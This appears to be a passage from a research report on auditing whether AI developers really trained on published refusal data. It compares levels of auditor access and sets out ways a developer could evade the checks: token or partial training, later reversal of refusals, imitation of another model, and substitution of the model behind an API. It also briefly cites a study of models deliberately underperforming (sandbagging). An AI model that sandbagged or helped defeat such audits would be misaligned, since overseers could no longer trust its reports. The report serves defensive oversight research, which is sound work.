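| Weights | Exact scores for any text; comparing the audited model with the public one | Standard for open models, rare for closed ones |
| Base model and checkpoints | Before-and-after comparisons; estimating how much data the developer skipped | Ai2 publishes them; Anthropic gives some testers a version without harmlessness training |
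| Training data and logs | Counting the examples used; repeating the training | Ai2 publishes its data; closed developers publish general descriptions |
| Presence during training | Issuing examples at random and watching the run that uses them | METR's employee-like access at Anthropic may come closest |

Developers of closed models mostly decide for themselves what access to offer. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that in March 2025 OpenAI returned log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position and Anthropic returned none. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, later tested 710 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Only 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities.

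Even those services are awkward for an auditor, because they report probabilities for what the model writes, whereas a test for refusal data needs the probability of a refusal that the auditor supplies. If the service lets a caller write the start of the answer, the auditor could feed in the published refusal one token at a time. But that takes one request per token, and the auditor gets no probability when the next token isn't among the 20 most likely.

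A regulator may start with only black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives an external regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who needs the company's cooperation to get deeper access. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access that they believe match the code's wording. The lowest, which they match to "best practice", is black-box access with minimal information. An auditor with only that level of access could not check a claim about refusal data unless somebody had planted marks in the data.

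### Whether chat access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits are too weak for serious scrutiny. A model accepts too many possible inputs for auditors to learn its general behavior by testing some of them. Auditors also can't study the parts of a product separately, so they can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or an input filter. And a developer that knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. They suggest letting auditors see the fine-tuning data and the weights from before and after fine-tuning so that they can judge a safety measure properly.

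Google took the opposite position in 2021 while lobbying the European Union on the AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access more carefully, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box audits show how the system actually behaves, and they work regardless of how the developer built it.

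Deeper access doesn't always help in practice either. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent searched for hidden behaviors in models and did best with tools that only let it chat with them. Tools that read the models' internals raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models and made little difference for another.

These experiments concern what a model does, but the refusal claim is about how the developer made it, and more chatting with the model won't settle that. Log-probabilities alone can provide some evidence of which data a developer used, so Casper and colleagues slightly overstate the need for outside-the-box access when they list evaluations of data as impossible without it. They are right that log-probabilities don't let anyone inspect the data itself.

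### Secrecy and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so their owners guard the weights even from some of their own staff. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven kinds of security risk, including theft, tampering and accidental exposure. They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defense research institute, with support from Google. In one of their cases, Meta gave LLaMA to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent. In another, a contractor left open a folder describing which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models.

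Log-probabilities also carry some risk because they can reveal details of a model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally pass on know-how, and that supervising outsiders takes staff time.

Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. A company can let auditors run tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or in a secure room on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Auditors can sign the same confidentiality agreements as employees, and may be less likely than employees to leak, since AI companies regularly try to hire one another's researchers.

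Checking the refusal claim also requires the developer to reveal less than people in this debate assume. For the statistical tests, the auditor needs the scores that two versions of the model give to some chosen texts, but not a copy of either version. A competitor would learn very little from average scores for 20,000 published refusals. Repeating the full training would reveal more, because the auditor would also need the rest of the fine-tuning data.

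### Secure arrangements that people have tried

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and OpenMined, which makes privacy software, have shown that outsiders can search a private training dataset without seeing it. The evaluator wrote a search program using mock data with the same layout. EleutherAI reviewed the program and ran it on more than 200,000 real documents, and the evaluator received only a summary. The search found between 57% and 79% of the documents about each of three biological agents.

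Searching for 20,000 known refusals would be easier, because the program could look for exact text and return a single number. But the evaluator had no proof that the program had run on the promised data, a problem that EleutherAI left to future work. An auditor would need a dataset hash that the developer had deposited before training.

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, can keep both sides' material secret. In 2024 OpenMined ran a small trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which it describes in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They tested GPT-2, standing in for Anthropic's own models, on five rows of data. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a larger trial in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The company put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model, into an enclave with safety prompts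 that no model had processed before, so that Google couldn't see the prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes what the evaluators still had to take on trust. Some of Google's code was too difficult to convert to open-source parts, so outsiders could not inspect all of it. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation of what the enclave was running. The main obstacle to wider use is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

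This arrangement could let an auditor use the same held-back refusals in many audits. An auditor can't safely reuse them once a developer has seen them, but the developer's model could score them inside an enclave that releases only the totals.

### Token training, and training on the marks alone

A developer could train on only a small part of the published set, or run through all of it once, briefly, just before the audit. Either would pass a statistical test that checks only whether the data was used at all, and brief training at the end might leave a clearer trace than honest training months earlier. The data subtraction test can catch partial training by putting an upper limit on the share of data skipped, but it requires checkpoints. Job logs would reveal the last-minute run, and reading them takes an engineer's time but no new training.

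The two-version method, in which a coin flip decides which wording of each refusal the developer receives, offers another way to catch partial use. Refusals that the developer never used should match the coin half the time. If it used a share *u* of the set, the expected match rate is therefore at most

*u* + (1 − *u*)/2 = (1 + *u*)/2

A developer that used a tenth of the set can't expect more than 55% matches, however many times it repeated that tenth. An average score has no such limit, because heavy repetition of a few examples can raise it. A match rate of *m* implies that the developer used at least a fraction 2*m* − 1 of the refusals, apart from sampling error. With 800 matches out of 1,000, that is 60%. A low match rate doesn't prove that the developer left refusals out, since an honest developer whose refusals left faint traces might also score 55%.

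A developer that trained only on the marked examples would pass any test for the marks. Marking every refusal avoids this problem. If some refusals are unmarked, the auditor can compare the unmarked ones that the developer received with similar ones that the auditor withheld at random. The two groups should score about the same if the developer skipped the unmarked refusals. This comparison requires log-probabilities and a few dozen to a few hundred withheld examples, depending on the reference model.

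The auditor should also supply the test examples. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that imperceptible changes to images not used in training could make membership tests misclassify them as training data, though a further test could usually detect the changes.

### Training that the developer later undoes

A developer could train on all 20,000 refusals and then train the model to comply more often. A record of the refusal stage would be genuine, and a statistical test would probably still find traces of the data. The reversal can also happen by accident, since even harmless further training can remove refusals. A refusal test on the released model is the easiest way to notice and takes a few thousand requests, but it can miss a change that affects only a narrow subject.

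If the change comes after the audit, somebody has to keep watching. Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to do so with log-probabilities. They send the single letter "x" to a service, ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so they compare averages from two periods:

*S* = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

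The method then shuffles the measurements between the two periods many times to see how often chance alone produces an *S* as large. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. LoRA fine-tuning was much harder to detect. In one small model, it moved the weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning after one step, and 250 times less after 256 steps.

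Chauvin and colleagues also watched 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two of the companies they contacted said they couldn't share details, and one of those added that it makes changes regularly. Outsiders can't tell whether a given change affected safety, because new chips or software can also shift the log-probabilities. A suspected change is therefore a reason to repeat the refusal test and ask for a new hash of the weights. Where a service returns no log-probabilities, an auditor needs a method that works from text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies this setting.

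### Refusals imitated from another model

A developer might train its model on answers from a rival's chatbot that had learned from the published refusals. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have copied its models in a similar way, through large numbers of automated queries. The developer's model could pass any refusal test, and perhaps also a statistical test of whether it was trained on the published refusals.

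Separate coin flips for each developer would catch this, but the auditor has to plan them before training. After training, the surest evidence is the fine-tuning data, because someone can read the answers and trace which system wrote them. An auditor without the data could test which chatbot the model resembles, but a match would not show whether the developer had also used the published set.

### A different model behind the same name

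Even a perfect training record doesn't help users if the company serves them a different model, and this happens in the market for resold access. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Harmfulness scores ranged from slightly below the official figure to nearly twice as high. The study covered resellers rather than developers, but an auditor who bought access from a reseller could end up testing the wrong model.

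It is hard to detect from text alone that a provider has substituted one model for another. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of a compressed version of the same model, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Another test, which compares the overall distribution of answers, did no better than chance when the provider used the compressed model for only 20% of requests. A provider could also recognize familiar test questions and send only those to the model it claims to use. Auditors should therefore use fresh requests that look like ordinary traffic.

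*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive text test for an auditor who has the weights of the model that the provider claims to serve. The auditor runs that model on each answer and computes

*z* = Σ(surprisal − expected surprisal) / √Σ(variance of surprisal)

where a token's surprisal is its negative log-probability and the sums run over all tokens in the answer. Honest providers use different settings, which shift the scores of all their answers together. The auditor corrects for this by choosing the sampling temperature, a setting for how random the answers are, that brings the average *z* closest to zero. The last step is to count the answers with a *z* above 3. If honest scores followed a bell curve, 200 answers would include about 0.3 of these on average. The actual cutoff comes from simulations of honest providers with many different settings.

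On 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate of the *API-TAIL* test was never above 6.9%. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests that cost less than $0.16 in total. The earlier method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected none of the 10% substitutions in the same comparison, once the researchers had allowed for honest differences in settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, *API-TAIL* never detected it when it answered 10% of requests, and detected it 7% of the time when it answered 25%.

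A version of the audited model with its refusals trained away could be even closer, writing almost the same text on everyday requests. The auditor would then have to send harmful requests, and an ordinary refusal test would work just as well. Log-probabilities are more sensitive, but Cai and colleagues found that they vary with hardware and software even for the same model.

An enclave that attests to the weights it is serving avoids most of this guesswork. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model inside an enclave, and it processed 3% less text per second with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% less with a single request. The developer has to agree to run its public service this way, and the auditor has to check that the attested hash matches the one from the audit.

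### Honest mismatch

A developer can fail a check without having lied. Three common changes to a dataset affect the tests differently:

- **Filtering.** If the developer removed a fifth of the examples as duplicates or poor answers, the average effect falls by about a fifth, and the auditor needs roughly 1.6 times as many pairs to detect it.
- **Rewriting.** If the developer replaced all the responses, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, it might pass a test for the originals no more often than one that used none of the data.
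- **Reweighting.** Training twice on 10,000 examples may raise the average score about as much as training once on 20,000, so an average can't distinguish them.

The developer should therefore declare, before the test, what it did. It could deposit a hash of the final text of every example, with the number of times it used each one, and word its claim to match. The auditor would test the declared version, so a developer that failed couldn't explain the failure afterwards by saying it had filtered the data. The auditor still needs some examples withheld at random for comparison, because those the filter removed were taken out for being different and would make a poor comparison set.

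None of the tests measures intent. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" for a mismatch between what a reseller advertises and what the fingerprint indicates, but say the mismatch doesn't establish what the operator intended. An auditor of refusal data could likewise report that a claim was inaccurate and leave the reason to be established through interviews and dated records.

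### What each level of access leaves undetected

For each row of the table, we assume that the auditor also has the access in the rows above it, runs a refusal test, and has some held-back examples. We also assume that nobody issued random versions of the refusals.

| Access | False claims that could still pass |
|---|---|
| Chat only | Almost any, provided the model refuses well in tests |
| Log-probabilities | Token training, imitated refusals, and a substitute already in place at the first measurement |
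| Fine-tuning access | The same, though refusals that disappear after a little training would raise doubts |
| Weights | Token training and imitated refusals; substitution by a very similar model |
| Base model and checkpoints | Imitated refusals; brief training on the whole set |
| Training data and logs | Claims backed by falsified records, or followed by training that the developer left out of them |
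| Presence during training | Changes to the model after the observers leave |

Coin flips made before training would remove imitated refusals from every row above "training data and logs" except "chat only". They would also expose a developer that used only a small part of the set, but not one that trained briefly on all of it. Serving the model from an attested enclave would address substitution and later changes, including those in the last row.

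### Experiments that could settle the disputes

A blind trial could measure how much each level of access helps auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is a small precedent. One team prepared models, and another had to work out which of them were deliberately underperforming. In the practice round, the auditors had 40 person-hours to examine three honest models and two dishonest ones. The honest models had no misleading features, which made false accusations easier to avoid.

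For refusal data, one team could fine-tune 120 copies of an open base model. Sixty would come with true claims, including some trained on filtered, rewritten or reweighted data, and 60 with false claims, 12 for each of the five kinds described above. Separate teams of auditors, each with a different level of access, would then judge every claim. If a team wrongly failed none of the 60 models with true claims, its true rate of wrongful failures would be below 4.9% with 95% confidence. If it caught all 12 false claims of one kind, it might still miss up to 22% of that kind, so a follow-up should focus on the kinds that proved hardest to catch. At the speed Jin and colleagues reported for an 8-billion-parameter model, one pass over a mixture like Tülu 3's for each of the 120 copies would take about 40 days in total on one machine.

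If the team with log-probabilities did nearly as well as the team with the training files, regulators would have little reason to demand the files for this purpose. If the log-probability team passed many developers that had used only a tenth of the data, the case for records or planted marks would be much stronger.

Monitoring needs a different trial, because Chauvin and colleagues could not confirm their 37 suspected changes. A company could serve a model for several months and, at random times, either change only the hardware or swap in a version with weaker refusals. Outside monitors would have to report when something changed and whether the change affected safety.

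The organizers could also use the 120 models to test whether evidence about training data is useful when a model already refuses well. After the audits, they would train every model further on the same ordinary instructions and repeat the refusal test. If the auditors' verdicts were better than the original refusal scores at predicting which models would keep refusing, customers who plan to fine-tune a model would have a practical reason to ask how its developer trained it.
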